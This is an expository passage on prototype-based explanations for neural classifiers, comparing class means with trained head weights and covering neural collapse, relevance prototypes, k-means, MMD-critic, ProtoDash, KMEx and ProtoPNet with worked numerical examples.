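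Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, view head weights more favourably. They took five image encoders trained on ImageNet-21K, which has 21,841 classes, and tested them on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Instead of using the full head, they assigned each image to the class whose weight vector had the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point, for example from 82.71% to 82.10% for BEiT. The lengths of the weight vectors and the head's constants therefore add little accuracy beyond what the vectors' directions provide.

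They also checked whether classes with neighbouring weight vectors are neighbours in a language model's embeddings of the class names. The weights matched the text better than averages of up to 50 images per class did, though the comparison somewhat favours the weights, which come from training on far more images. This finding is compatible with Boubekki and Clemmensen's result, because a weight vector can be far from every photograph of a sparrow and still be correctly placed relative to the weight vectors for finches and gulls. Such a vector is useful for relating classes to one another but is a bad starting point for finding a typical photograph.

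### Neural collapse

Under some conditions, training removes the difference between means and weights. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network on seven data sets and continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. During this late phase, the embeddings of each class contracted towards their mean. The centred class means approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron for four classes. The head's weights came to point along the centred means. As training went on, the proportion of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagreed shrank towards zero.

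A result from 1990, which Papyan and colleagues build on, helps to explain why these changes occur together. If the embeddings are fixed, the classes are equally large and the loss is the squared error, the best weights for class $k$ are

$$w_k = \frac{1}{C}\,\Sigma_x^{+}\,(m_k - \bar m),$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of all embeddings and $\Sigma_x^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of their covariance matrix, a version of the inverse that also exists when the data do not vary in every direction. This is the same kind of correction as in the bird example. Once every class has shrunk to a point, there is no variation within classes left to correct. The matrix then reflects only the spread of the class means, which is equal in every direction they span. Multiplying by it changes the length of $m_k - \bar m$ but not its direction, so the weights are proportional to the centred means. Since these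 are equally long, the highest score belongs to the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues prove a similar result for the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use.

If the bird network collapsed completely, every gull in the training set would have the embedding (1, 0) and every sparrow (−1, 0). The embeddings would no longer vary with the background, so giving it weight would not help the head classify them. The encoder would have to correct for sunlight in its earlier layers, and the class means of the final embeddings could not show that correction.

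Complete collapse is an idealisation. It would give every training example a cosine of 1 with its class mean, whereas Boubekki and Clemmensen's average cosines are between 0.79 and 0.93. Méndez and colleagues point out that large-scale training often violates the theory's usual assumptions of balanced classes, no training errors and no more classes than the embedding has entries. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the embeddings of test images did not collapse in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This is compatible with the agreement on test images that Papyan and colleagues found, because an embedding can be far from every class mean and still be closest to the right one.

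A developer can check a particular model with two measures used in *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of language models: the cosine between each class's weights and its mean, and how often the head and the nearest-mean rule agree on test data. Agreement matters more for an explanation, because a cosine well below 1 does not necessarily change any decisions.

### Structure that survives the collapse

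A network can still separate different kinds of example within a class after its classes have contracted. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", and trained a ResNet-18 on only these five labels. The usual measurements showed neural collapse into five tight groups, but the small variation left within each group formed two subgroups that matched the original classes.

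To test how well the embeddings separated CIFAR-10's ten classes, Yang and colleagues reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and split each of the five groups in two with k-means. They then used the ten subgroups as labels to train a new linear head on the original embeddings, and matched the subgroups to the class names in the way that gave the best result. The head classified more than 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as a network trained on all ten labels. The subgroups remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

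The effect depends on the network and on how different the merged classes are. Yang and colleagues found it in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design. When they trained a network on CIFAR-100's 20 natural categories, each containing five classes, bicycles and motorcycles remained mixed, as did crabs and lobsters. Buses, pickup trucks and trains were distinct from the bicycles and motorcycles, although all five share a category.

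In a collapsed network like this one, the mean of the class "airplane or dog" summarizes the head's decision rule well, because the head's weights point along it and the nearest-mean rule almost always gives the same answers. But the training image nearest to that mean shows either an airplane or a dog, and someone who sees only the dog will misunderstand the class, which also includes airplanes.

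*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes something similar in a model that matches photographs of organisms to their scientific names. After training, the embeddings still varied with appearance within a species, but in directions at right angles to the differences between species. Two photographs of one species can therefore have clearly different embeddings without changing which species the model predicts. Either photograph, used as a prototype, will show a person details that did not affect the prediction.

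### Class means in encoders that have not collapsed

Many current encoders learn without class labels, so nothing in their training pulls embeddings of the same class together. Avidan and colleagues show that class means can still predict the class well. Their main test uses the largest DINOv3 encoder and the roughly 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet-1K. With 1,000 class means, each computed without the photograph under test, their classifier labels 85.5% of the photographs correctly. It does so even though the classes are not compact. The typical distance between an embedding and its class mean is, on average, about 1.5 times the length of the mean.

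To see where the remaining errors come from, write the embedding of a photograph from class $k$ as $z = m_k + e$, where $e$ is its deviation from the class mean, and let $\hat m$ denote a mean rescaled to length one. The lead of the true class over another class $j$ is then

$$\hat m_k\cdot z - \hat m_j\cdot z = \lVert m_k\rVert\,(1 - \hat m_k\cdot\hat m_j) + e\cdot(\hat m_k - \hat m_j).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the means and is never negative. An error therefore requires a deviation that points towards the wrong class's mean, or away from the correct one, strongly enough to outweigh this term.

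Avidan and colleagues tested whether such alignment explains the errors. For each class, they applied one random rotation to all the deviations from the class mean, then added the mean back. This preserves the class means, the size of each class and all distances within a class, and changes only the directions in which the examples deviate relative to the class means. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%.

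The reason is that random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given vector. After the rotation, only about 1/64 (1.6%) of a deviation's length typically lies along another class's mean. In the real embeddings, an average of 12% lies along the mean of the strongest competing class. So the errors come from photographs that differ from their own class mean in the direction of another class. Avidan and colleagues also rotated the class means relative to each other, which made very little further difference.

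They then stretched the deviations instead of rotating them, and accuracy levelled off at 39.2%. If the deviations were unrelated to the class means, enough stretching would have reduced it to chance, which is 0.1%. Examples vary more along their own class's mean than along the means of other classes, as if some photographs were stronger examples of the class than others, although this accounts for only a small part of the total variation. Because deviations average to zero, roughly half of them point away from the class mean, so 39.2% is not far below the highest accuracy one could expect. In 930 of the 1,000 classes, the spread along the class's own mean was greater than along any other class's mean. Accuracy averaged 87.4% in these classes and 60.1% in the other 70.

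Only a few classes compete seriously for any one photograph. When each class was limited to six competitors, chosen because its examples vary most along their means, accuracy was within 3% of its value with all 1,000 classes. With 37 competitors, it was within 1%. Avidan and colleagues also recorded the highest-scoring wrong class for each of the roughly 1,300 photographs in a class. On average, the same wrong class scored highest for more than half of the photographs, and about 14 wrong classes accounted for 90% of them.

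Many of the rivals make sense to a person, such as the snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah for the leopard. Others share a setting with the class but don't look like it, such as "plate" for the king crab and "stage" for the flute. This suggests that the way king crab is served pulls some photographs of it towards "plate", which a single typical photograph of a king crab would not reveal. The distances between class means are not an adequate substitute either, since Avidan and colleagues found that spread identified the relevant rivals better than closeness of means did.

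They predicted the accuracy of each class from these spreads, the angles between means, and one scale factor fitted for the whole model. The predictions correlated at 0.95 with the measured accuracies. The rotation result also held across the other image, sound and language models they examined, with accuracies of at least 99.9% in those they tabulate. Greater accuracy did not require tighter classes. In the Qwen3 family of language models, the average spread grew slightly from the smallest model to the largest, while accuracy at predicting the next word from a set of 320 rose from 41% to 57%.

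### Comparing means with trained heads

All these experiments concern a classifier built from class means. Avidan and colleagues use it partly as a stand-in for a trained linear head, and they compare the two in an appendix. They trained a linear support vector machine on 90% of each model's embeddings, computed class means from the same 90%, and tested both classifiers on the rest.

| Type of model | Average lead of the trained classifier (percentage points) | Average correlation of per-class accuracies |
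|---|---|---|
| Image encoders | 4.7 | 0.87 |
| Sound encoders | 8.8 | 0.82 |
| Language models that predict the next word | 6.3 | 0.76 |
| Language models that fill in a masked word | 12.1 | 0.58 |

The lead was 3.0 points for the largest DINOv3 encoder and smallest, at −0.5 to 1.6 points, for the three image encoders trained on class labels. This fits the theory of neural collapse, in which training with labels pushes the class means and the best weights together. Boubekki and Clemmensen similarly lost at most half a point when they replaced a trained head with five or ten means per class. Avidan and colleagues leave open what the trained classifier exploits in the masked-word models. Correlated features are one possibility, since they produced an 11-point gap in the bird example.

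The comparison is good evidence that class means and trained heads have high or low accuracy on the same classes, but weaker evidence that they make the same decisions, because it compares accuracies instead of answers to individual inputs. Two classifiers with accuracies of 85% and 88% could disagree on up to 27% of images. Even if they agreed on every image, they could still differ in which changes to an image would change their answers. For example, a head that corrects for sunlight and one that ignores it will agree on any photograph taken in average light, but only the first responds when someone darkens the background.

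### Prototypes built from relevance scores

A prototype can reflect the decision rule by summarising how the network used each feature instead of how strongly the feature was present. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) does this with a post-hoc method called Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX).

PCX begins with relevance scores, which divide a class score among the neurons of a chosen layer. In the last layer, these can be calculated by multiplying each entry of the embedding by its weight. For the sparrow photograph, the embedding (2, 1, 6) and the weights (3, 1, 1) give relevances of 6, 1 and 6, which add up to the score of 13. An entry with a weight of zero has no relevance, however large it is. For earlier layers, Dreyer and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network and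 divides it at each step according to how much each neuron contributed.

PCX computes a relevance vector for every training image of a class and fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors. The mixture describes them as one or more clouds, each with its own pattern of spread and a centre that serves as a prototype. PCX displays the training image nearest to each prototype, with heatmaps and further examples that show what the most relevant neurons respond to. For a new image, it subtracts the prototype from the image's relevance vector. In one case the network recognises a flamingo, but the difference shows that water contributed more than usual and the colour red less.

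In the bird example, the relevance of the plumage to the gull score is its brightness, and the relevance of the background is −0.8 times its brightness. Averaged over all gulls, these are 1 and 0, so even the mean relevance vector does not show that the classifier uses the background. The standard deviation of the background's relevance, which is 0.8, does show this, as does the comparison for a single image. The photograph at (0.3, 1.5) has relevances of 0.3 and −1.2, so its bright background counted heavily against "gull". A mean of embeddings does not allow this comparison because it contains no information about the weights.

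Relevance for one class's score can still mislead about the choice between two classes. The third entry of the sparrow photograph contributed 6 of the 13 points in the sparrow score, but it contributed the same 6 points to the gull score. Dividing the difference between the two scores among the entries solves this. The weights for "gull" are (1, 2, 1), so the three entries contribute 4, −1 and 0 to the sparrow's lead of 3.

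Dreyer and colleagues compared relevance scores with activations (how strongly each neuron responds) in three image networks, using 20 ImageNet classes. In one test, they built one prototype for each of eight related animal classes and matched new images to the nearest prototype. With relevance scores, 56%, 67% and 71% of the matches were correct in the three networks, against 25%, 42% and 36% with average activations. Part of this advantage may come simply from computing each relevance vector for a particular class, which gives it information about that class's weights.

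A second test bears more directly on faithfulness. Dreyer and colleagues switched off the neurons ranked highest in the nearest prototype and measured how far the class score fell. Relevance prototypes did slightly better than average activations in all three networks, scoring 12.2, 14.2 and 7.4 on the paper's scale against 11.1, 13.1 and 5.9. In two of the networks, relevance prototypes changed more than average activations when recomputed from different subsets of the data.

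Prototypes are most clearly useful for finding features that a network should not rely on. For ImageNet's "carton" class, the prototype's most characteristic feature was a faint grey watermark in Chinese that covers the whole image. A person who saw only the displayed photograph would probably look at the box. Even someone who noticed the watermark could not tell from the photograph whether the network used it or had merely been trained on many photographs that had one. In another case, a network mistook a blurred picture of an unrelated scene for a "Windsor tie". Comparing the picture with the prototype traced the error to blur, which is common in the training images for that class.

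With few prototypes, PCX still missed some of what the network had learned about cartons. A group of training images far from the prototype showed cats sitting in boxes, and the network used the cats' features as evidence for "carton". These images got their own prototype only when Dreyer and colleagues added more prototypes for the class.

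## Using several prototypes for each class

The simplest way to handle a class with several groups is to add prototypes, as Dreyer and colleagues did for cartons. This requires a criterion that spreads the prototypes over the groups. Most of the criteria below come from work on summarising data sets, but researchers can also apply them to a network's embeddings.

### K-means and k-medoids

K-means, which alternates between assigning examples to the nearest group mean and recomputing the means, can also run on the embeddings of a single class. Its $L$ centres $p_1, \dots, p_L$ then serve as the prototypes. The aim is a small total squared distance,

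$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\,\lVert z_i - p_j\rVert^2 .$$

For the class with examples at −11, −10, −9, 9, 10 and 11, a single centre lies at 0, and the squared distances from the examples to it add up to 604. With two centres, k-means places one in the middle of each group, at −10 and 10, and the sum of squared distances to the nearest centre drops to 4.

K-medoids uses training examples as centres and usually adds up unsquared distances. The single medoid of this class was 9 or −9, with a total distance of 60. The two medoids are −10 and 10, with a total of 4. Each is the most typical member of its group, since its distances to the other group no longer count.

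An outlier can prevent two prototypes from representing the two groups. Suppose the class has a seventh example at 40. The best two centres for k-means are then 0 and 40, with a total squared distance of 604, compared with 679 if the outlier stays in the right-hand group. The prototype at 40 represents only the outlier, and the one at 0 lies where there are no examples. K-means needs a third centre to recover −10 and 10.

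K-medoids is less affected by the outlier. It keeps −10 and 10 as medoids (10 ties with 11), with a total distance of 34, compared with 60 if the outlier had its own medoid. But if the outlier lay beyond 66, giving it a medoid would produce a smaller total distance. Under plain distance, a single medoid is robust to one outlier however far away it is, but this no longer holds with two or more medoids.

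### Covering a class with balls

K-means and k-medoids, when run on one class at a time, also ignore where the other classes lie. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, take the other classes into account. They draw a ball of fixed radius $\varepsilon$ around each prototype, which covers every example closer than $\varepsilon$. A good set of prototypes covers as many examples of its own class as possible and as few of the other classes, using few balls. For each class, they minimise

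$$\text{(own examples left uncovered)} + \text{(wrong examples covered)} + \lambda\,\text{(number of prototypes)},$$

where an example of another class counts once for every ball that covers it. They usually set $\lambda$ to one divided by the number of training examples, which is so small that it only breaks ties.

This is a version of the set-cover problem, which is too hard to solve exactly for large data sets, so Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy algorithm. At each step, it counts how many examples of the class each candidate's ball would cover for the first time, then subtracts $\lambda$ and the number of examples from other classes in the ball. It adds the candidate with the highest result and stops when no result is positive.

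With a radius of 1.5, a ball around 10 covers 9, 10 and 11, while a ball around 9 covers only two points, so the algorithm picks 10 and −10. If four gulls lay close to the sparrow at 10, every ball on that side would cover more gulls than sparrows, and the group would get no prototype. Bien and Tibshirani saw this in a collection of proteins, where groups with too many neighbours from the other class had no prototypes. The prototypes therefore show the clear cases of a class but can leave out the region where it overlaps with another, which is where a classifier is most likely to make mistakes.

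Whether an outlier becomes a prototype depends on $\lambda$. A ball around the example at 40 covers only that example, so its net gain is $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is less than 1, the algorithm selects the outlier after the other prototypes, and if $\lambda$ is greater than 1, it leaves the outlier out.

Bien and Tibshirani applied the method to 7,291 images of handwritten digits from US postal codes, using a distance that ignores small changes in stroke thickness and orientation. The first prototype was a 1 whose ball covered 986 of the 1,005 images of that digit and only four images of other digits. The most accurate solution had seven prototypes for the digit 1 but 493 for the 1,194 zeros, because people write zeros in more varied ways. K-medoids would have required choosing these numbers in advance. The method compared the images directly, so these prototype counts describe the handwriting,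 not a neural network.

### MMD-critic and its criticisms

A set of prototypes can also be good in the sense that it is distributed like the data. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, use this idea in a method called MMD-critic. It measures the similarity of two examples with a kernel, for instance

$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

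which is 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for distant ones. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of examples through their average similarities and is small when the sets are distributed alike. Choosing the set $S$ of prototypes with the smallest squared MMD from the whole class amounts to maximising

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S}k(z_i,z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(z_i,z_j).$$

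The left-hand term rewards prototypes that resemble many examples, and the right-hand term penalises prototypes that resemble one another. With a single prototype, the penalty is constant, so the method picks the training example where the data are densest. This is close to the mode that Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán recommend, but it has to be a real example.

MMD-critic also selects greedily, adding whichever example raises $J$ most. For the original six numbers and $\sigma = 1$, 10 and −10 tie for the first choice. If it takes 10, adding −10 next gives $J = 0.24$, while adding 9 gives $J = -0.14$ because 9 is too similar to 10. The two prototypes are again the middle numbers of the groups.

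Kim and colleagues cite a classic theorem that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible value if the objective has certain properties. This guarantee is of little use in practice. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a reading group, lists the conditions under which it is supposed to hold. For a class of 1,000 examples, they require that no two different examples have a similarity above about one billionth. With such a kernel, hardly any example would count as similar to another.

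After choosing the prototypes, MMD-critic looks for criticisms, the examples that the prototypes represent badly. It uses the witness function

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,z_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,z_j),$$

which is positive where the prototypes are too sparse and negative where they are too dense. Criticisms are examples at which $f$ is large in absolute value, with an extra term that favours examples unlike one another. In the class with the outlier at 40, the prototypes are still 10 and −10. The witness function is 0.14 at 40 and about −0.05 at each of the other four examples, so 40 is the criticism. A person sees the outlier, but with a label that marks it as unusual. With three prototypes instead of two, however, MMD-critic would choose 40 as the third prototype.

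Kim and colleagues ran the method on a network's embeddings of ImageNet images of two dog breeds. The criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives a similar example from CIFAR-10, where many criticisms for the airplane class show planes on a white background. The survey presents this as evidence that the sky is important for the class. This is a reasonable claim about the photographs, most of which show planes in the sky, but it does not show that any particular network uses the sky to recognise planes.

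Kim and colleagues also tested whether criticisms help people. Four participants saw different selections of examples, then assigned each new photograph to one of six groups, such as kinds of fox.

| Examples shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random examples | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

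With four people and standard deviations between 20 and 41 percentage points in accuracy, the difference between the top two rows could easily be chance. In the reviews that the conference, NIPS (2016), published with the paper, one reviewer objected that criticisms look much like outliers and that the paper did not compare them with any outlier-detection method. Another suspected that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well. The task also tested how well people understood the groups, not whether they could predict a network's decisions.

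### Weighted prototypes

MMD-critic gives all its prototypes the same weight, which can leave a small group without a prototype. Suppose a class consists of two groups of nearly identical examples, far apart, one with 90 examples and the other with 10. With two prototypes, MMD-critic puts both in the larger group, because placing one in each would give the smaller group half the weight when it has only 10% of the examples. With $m$ prototypes, the smaller of two such groups is certain to get one only if its share of the class exceeds $1/(2m)$, so a group of 10% needs a total of at least six prototypes.

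Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, remove this restriction by giving each prototype its own weight $w_j$, which can't be negative. Their method maximises

$$\sum_{j} w_j\,\mu_j - \frac12\sum_{i,j}w_i w_j\,k(z_i,z_j),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average similarity of example $j$ to the whole class. At each step, ProtoDash picks the example whose similarity to the class is least accounted for by the current prototypes, meaning the one with the largest $\mu_j - \sum_i w_i k(z_i,z_j)$, and then recomputes all the weights.

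In the class with groups of 90 and 10, the first prototype comes from the larger group and gets a weight of 0.9. This covers that whole group, so the next prototype comes from the smaller one, with a weight of 0.1. Two examples now represent both groups, and the weights show how common each group is. An outlier can still become a prototype, but its low weight shows that it is rare. For the seven numbers, three prototypes would be 10, −10 and 40, with weights of about 0.32, 0.32 and 0.14. Gurumoorthy and colleagues therefore treat the examples with the lowest weights as criticisms, so the same procedure finds both prototypes and criticisms.

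The weights describe how well the prototypes represent the data. They are not the weights of the linear head, and a prototype with a high weight does not necessarily matter more to the network's decisions.

### Choosing the number

For k-means, k-medoids and MMD-critic, a person has to choose the number of prototypes. Too few prototypes merge groups that should be separate, as the single mean at 0 does, while too many split groups that belong together. With three centres, k-means divides the six numbers into one complete group and two parts of the other, for example with centres at −10, 9 and 10.5. Someone who saw these prototypes might look for a distinction between 9 and 10.5 that does not exist.

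The lowest achievable k-means total never rises as centres are added, so it can't determine the number of prototypes on its own. The size of each drop is more informative. A second centre reduces the total from 604 to 4, but a third reduces it only to 2.5, which suggests two groups. The difference is seldom this clear with real embeddings. Kim and colleagues list rules for choosing the numbers of prototypes and criticisms as future work. ProtoDash can stop once another prototype would improve the objective by less than a chosen amount.

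The covering method requires choosing a radius instead of the number of prototypes. A radius below 1 gives each of the six examples its own prototype, and one above 20 lets a single ball around 9 cover both groups. Between 2 and 18, two balls are enough, but a ball around any member of a group covers the whole group, so the method may choose 11 as a prototype instead of the more typical 10.

Bien and Tibshirani suggest choosing the radius by cross-validation, testing different values on held-out parts of the training data and keeping the most accurate. But the most accurate set of prototypes can be too large for a person to study. On the postal digits, the lowest test error was 2.49%, with 3,372 prototypes, or 46% of the training images. Using all the training images as prototypes gave an error of 3.09%. After the first 458 prototypes, each new one covered only itself. For an explanation,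 it makes more sense to show the first few greedy choices and how many examples each covers, as Bien and Tibshirani did for the first 88.

### Replacing the trained head with k-means

All these methods can summarise an encoder's embeddings while the linear head still classifies the inputs. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) introduces KMEx, which replaces the linear head. KMEx leaves the encoder unchanged, runs k-means on the embeddings of each class, and assigns each new input the class of the nearest centre. To show people a centre, it displays the closest training image.

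On seven image datasets, KMEx's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original ResNet34's. The result depends on how the centres are chosen. When Gautam and colleagues used bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits groups in two, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.3% to 51.1%.

Boubekki and Clemmensen repeated the comparison with five prototypes per class on MNIST and STL10, and ten on CUB-200. The last row of the table gives the largest share of test images on which two heads with these accuracies could disagree.

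| | MNIST | STL10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, original head | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| Test accuracy, KMEx | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Largest possible disagreement | 1.2% | 28.3% | 42.3% |

KMEx is accurate enough to be a good replacement for the head. Whether it also explains the old head depends on how often the two give the same answer. On MNIST, their accuracies are so high that they must agree on nearly every image, but for STL10 and CUB-200, agreement can't be determined from the accuracies. The heads probably disagree far less often than the accuracies allow, because both receive the same embeddings and difficult images tend to mislead both. But Gautam and colleagues do not report how often the heads agree on individual images, and Boubekki and Clemmensen compare only accuracies and cosines. Papyan and colleagues did measure agreement, but for a single mean per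 class and in networks trained until their classes had collapsed.

Gautam and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to produce heatmaps explaining individual images, 100 from each collection's test set, and measured how far KMEx's heatmaps diverged from the original network's. On CIFAR-10 the divergence was 0.12, compared with 0.61 to 0.90 for three networks trained with built-in prototypes. They expected the low divergence because KMEx shares the original network's encoder, where most of the computation takes place. Similar heatmaps are therefore little evidence of whether the two heads use the embedding in the same way.

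In the gull and sparrow example, accuracy was 84% with one mean per class and 95% with the best linear head. With two prototypes per class, k-means places the gulls' prototypes at about (1.76, 0.76) and (0.24, −0.76) and the sparrows' at about (−0.24, 0.76) and (−1.76, −0.76). Each class has one prototype with a bright background and one with a dark background, so a person can see that the light changes how pale the bird looks.

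Accuracy also rises, to about 91%. The photograph at (0.3, 1.5), which the single means misclassified as a gull, is now closest to the sparrow in bright light. Still, the two-prototype rule and the linear head disagree on about 7% of photographs, nearly twice the gap between their accuracies. For example, the linear head gives the photograph at (0.6, 0.5) a score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and classifies it as a gull, but the nearest prototype is a sparrow. If KMEx displayed that sparrow to explain the original network's answer, the explanation would contradict the answer.

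Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion produces "another model", KMEx. The prototypes faithfully explain KMEx's predictions, but a developer who keeps the original head should avoid using them to explain any prediction on which the two heads differ.

### A subclass that a single prototype conceals

A network with high overall accuracy can still perform badly on a group within a class. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes a network for detecting pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, in chest X-rays. Most of the positive X-rays showed patients who were already being treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. On untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous, the network performed far worse than its overall results suggested.

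*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives further evidence that networks rely on the drain. In two large X-ray collections, the model's confidence that a patient had pneumothorax was consistently higher when a drain was present. This was true for men and women, and for patients with and without the condition.

Most positive examples contain a drain, so the medoid of the class would probably show one too. Someone who saw only this image would have no reason to suspect that the class includes untreated patients. If untreated patients made up a fifth of the class and formed a tight group of their own, MMD-critic would need at least three prototypes to show one of them, while ProtoDash would need two.

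Checking accuracy separately for each subclass is more direct, but it requires subclass labels. CheXpert, a widely used X-ray collection, has no labels for drains, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a second network to detect them and discarded the images on which that network was uncertain.

Clustering the embeddings needs no such labels, but it can miss a subclass. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make networks suppress variation irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how an image was taken. Patients who differ in this way may not form separate clusters. If the network makes more errors on some of these patients, their embeddings must differ from those of other patients, but the difference may be too small or scattered for k-means to find. Clustering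 is more likely to separate patients with drains from those without, because drains visibly affect the network's confidence.

Gautam and colleagues tested how well prototypes represent subclasses in CelebA, a set of portraits labeled with 40 attributes. They trained networks only to distinguish men from women, then counted how many attributes appeared in the images nearest to the prototypes. KMEx covered more attributes as the number of prototypes grew. However, a prototype that shows the right subclass does not reveal whether the network classifies that subclass accurately. If a prototype is an X-ray of an untreated patient, for example, someone still has to collect more such X-rays and count the network's errors.

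## Prototypes trained together with the classifier

Clustering places prototypes where the embeddings are dense, even if those regions don't help tell the classes apart. Training a prototype together with the classifier moves it to where it reduces the loss. The encoder changes at the same time, so training can also move the examples' embeddings towards the prototypes.

### Whole-image prototypes

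In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to LeNet-5, a 1998 network that compared its input with a stored model of each class. In 2017, Li and colleagues designed a network around the same idea that also let people see the prototypes.

The encoder compresses a 784-pixel image of a digit into a vector of 40 numbers, and a decoder turns such vectors back into images. The network has 15 prototype vectors, which start at random positions. It computes the squared distance from the image's vector to each prototype, and the last layer turns the 15 distances into class scores. A smaller distance means a closer match, so the important weights are negative. For example, the prototype that decodes to a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for that class, so an image far from it gets a much lower score for 0.

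Training minimises the classification error, the decoder's reconstruction error and two further terms. For $n$ training examples with embeddings $z_i$ and $m$ prototypes $p_j$, these are

$$R_1 = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i \lVert p_j - z_i\rVert^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j \lVert z_i - p_j\rVert^2 .$$

$R_1$ is small when every prototype is close to some training example, and $R_2$ is small when every training example is close to some prototype.

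Suppose three sparrows have embeddings at 0, 1 and 2, three gulls have embeddings at 4, 5 and 21, and the network assigns each input the class of the nearer of two prototypes. If the prototypes are the class means, 1 and 10, the boundary is at 5.5 and two gulls are misclassified as sparrows. Moving the gull prototype to 5 puts the boundary at 3 and corrects both errors. The outlier at 21 has almost no effect on this move because it is on the correct side either way.

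But prototypes at −10 and 16 also put the boundary at 3, although neither is close to any example. The usual cross-entropy loss is even lower for this pair, because the differences between distances are larger, which makes the predictions more confident. The two extra terms are lower for prototypes at 1 and 5, where $R_1$ is 0 and $R_2$ is 43.2, than for the distant pair, where $R_1$ is 62.5 and $R_2$ is 109.2.

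Nearly all of that 43.2 comes from the outlier. $R_2$ is the k-means total divided by the number of examples, and it does not use the class labels. Minimizing $R_2$ alone would put one prototype at 21 and the other at 2.4, among both sparrows and gulls. How far an outlier pulls a prototype therefore depends on how $R_2$ is weighted against the classification error.

Li and colleagues tested the two terms on pictures of cars, where the class was the viewing angle. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes did not look like real cars. Without $R_2$, some prototypes resembled each other, and the set did not represent all the data.

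On handwritten digits, the network classified 99.22% of test images correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. Three of the 15 prototypes were 6s with different loops, so the method can show several styles within a class. Another prototype looked like a 2, but its weight was only −2.69 for class 2, compared with −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8. Distance from this prototype therefore lowers the scores for 7 and 8 more than the score for 2. It helps separate these three digits from the other seven, so a person who took it for a typical 2 would miss most of its role in the classification.

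The car prototypes all had the same average colour, and Li and colleagues infer from this that the network had learned to ignore colour. The images alone can't establish this, because $R_2$ pulls each prototype towards the mean of the nearby examples, and averaging cars of many colours would give a similar result.

### Patches instead of whole images

Li's decoder did not produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) therefore dropped the decoder and made each prototype represent a patch of an image, such as a bird's head. Most later work followed the design of its network, ProtoPNet.

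ProtoPNet's encoder turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of local vectors $h_r$. Each bird species has ten prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. The network compares a prototype $p_j$ with all 49 local vectors and keeps the best match:

$$s_j = \max_r \;\log\frac{\lVert h_r - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert h_r - p_j\rVert^2 + \varepsilon} .$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If it is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for an exact match, 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01 and 0.7 at a squared distance of 1.

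The last layer computes each species' score as a weighted sum of the similarities. During the first stage of training, a prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for a prototype of that species' head had a similarity of 3.954, at a squared distance of about 0.02. The best match for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head had a similarity of 1.447, at a squared distance of about 0.31. From these two prototypes, the clay-coloured sparrow gets 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 points and the Brewer's sparrow gets 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. The full scores add the contributions of all the other prototypes in the same way.

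Two terms in the loss shape the embedding space. The cluster cost is

$$\text{Clst} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j \in \text{own class}}\;\min_r\;\lVert h_r^{(i)} - p_j\rVert^2 ,$$

and the separation cost is the same expression for prototypes of other classes, with a minus sign. Together they reward a network in which every training image has at least one patch near a prototype of its own species and no patch near a prototype of another.

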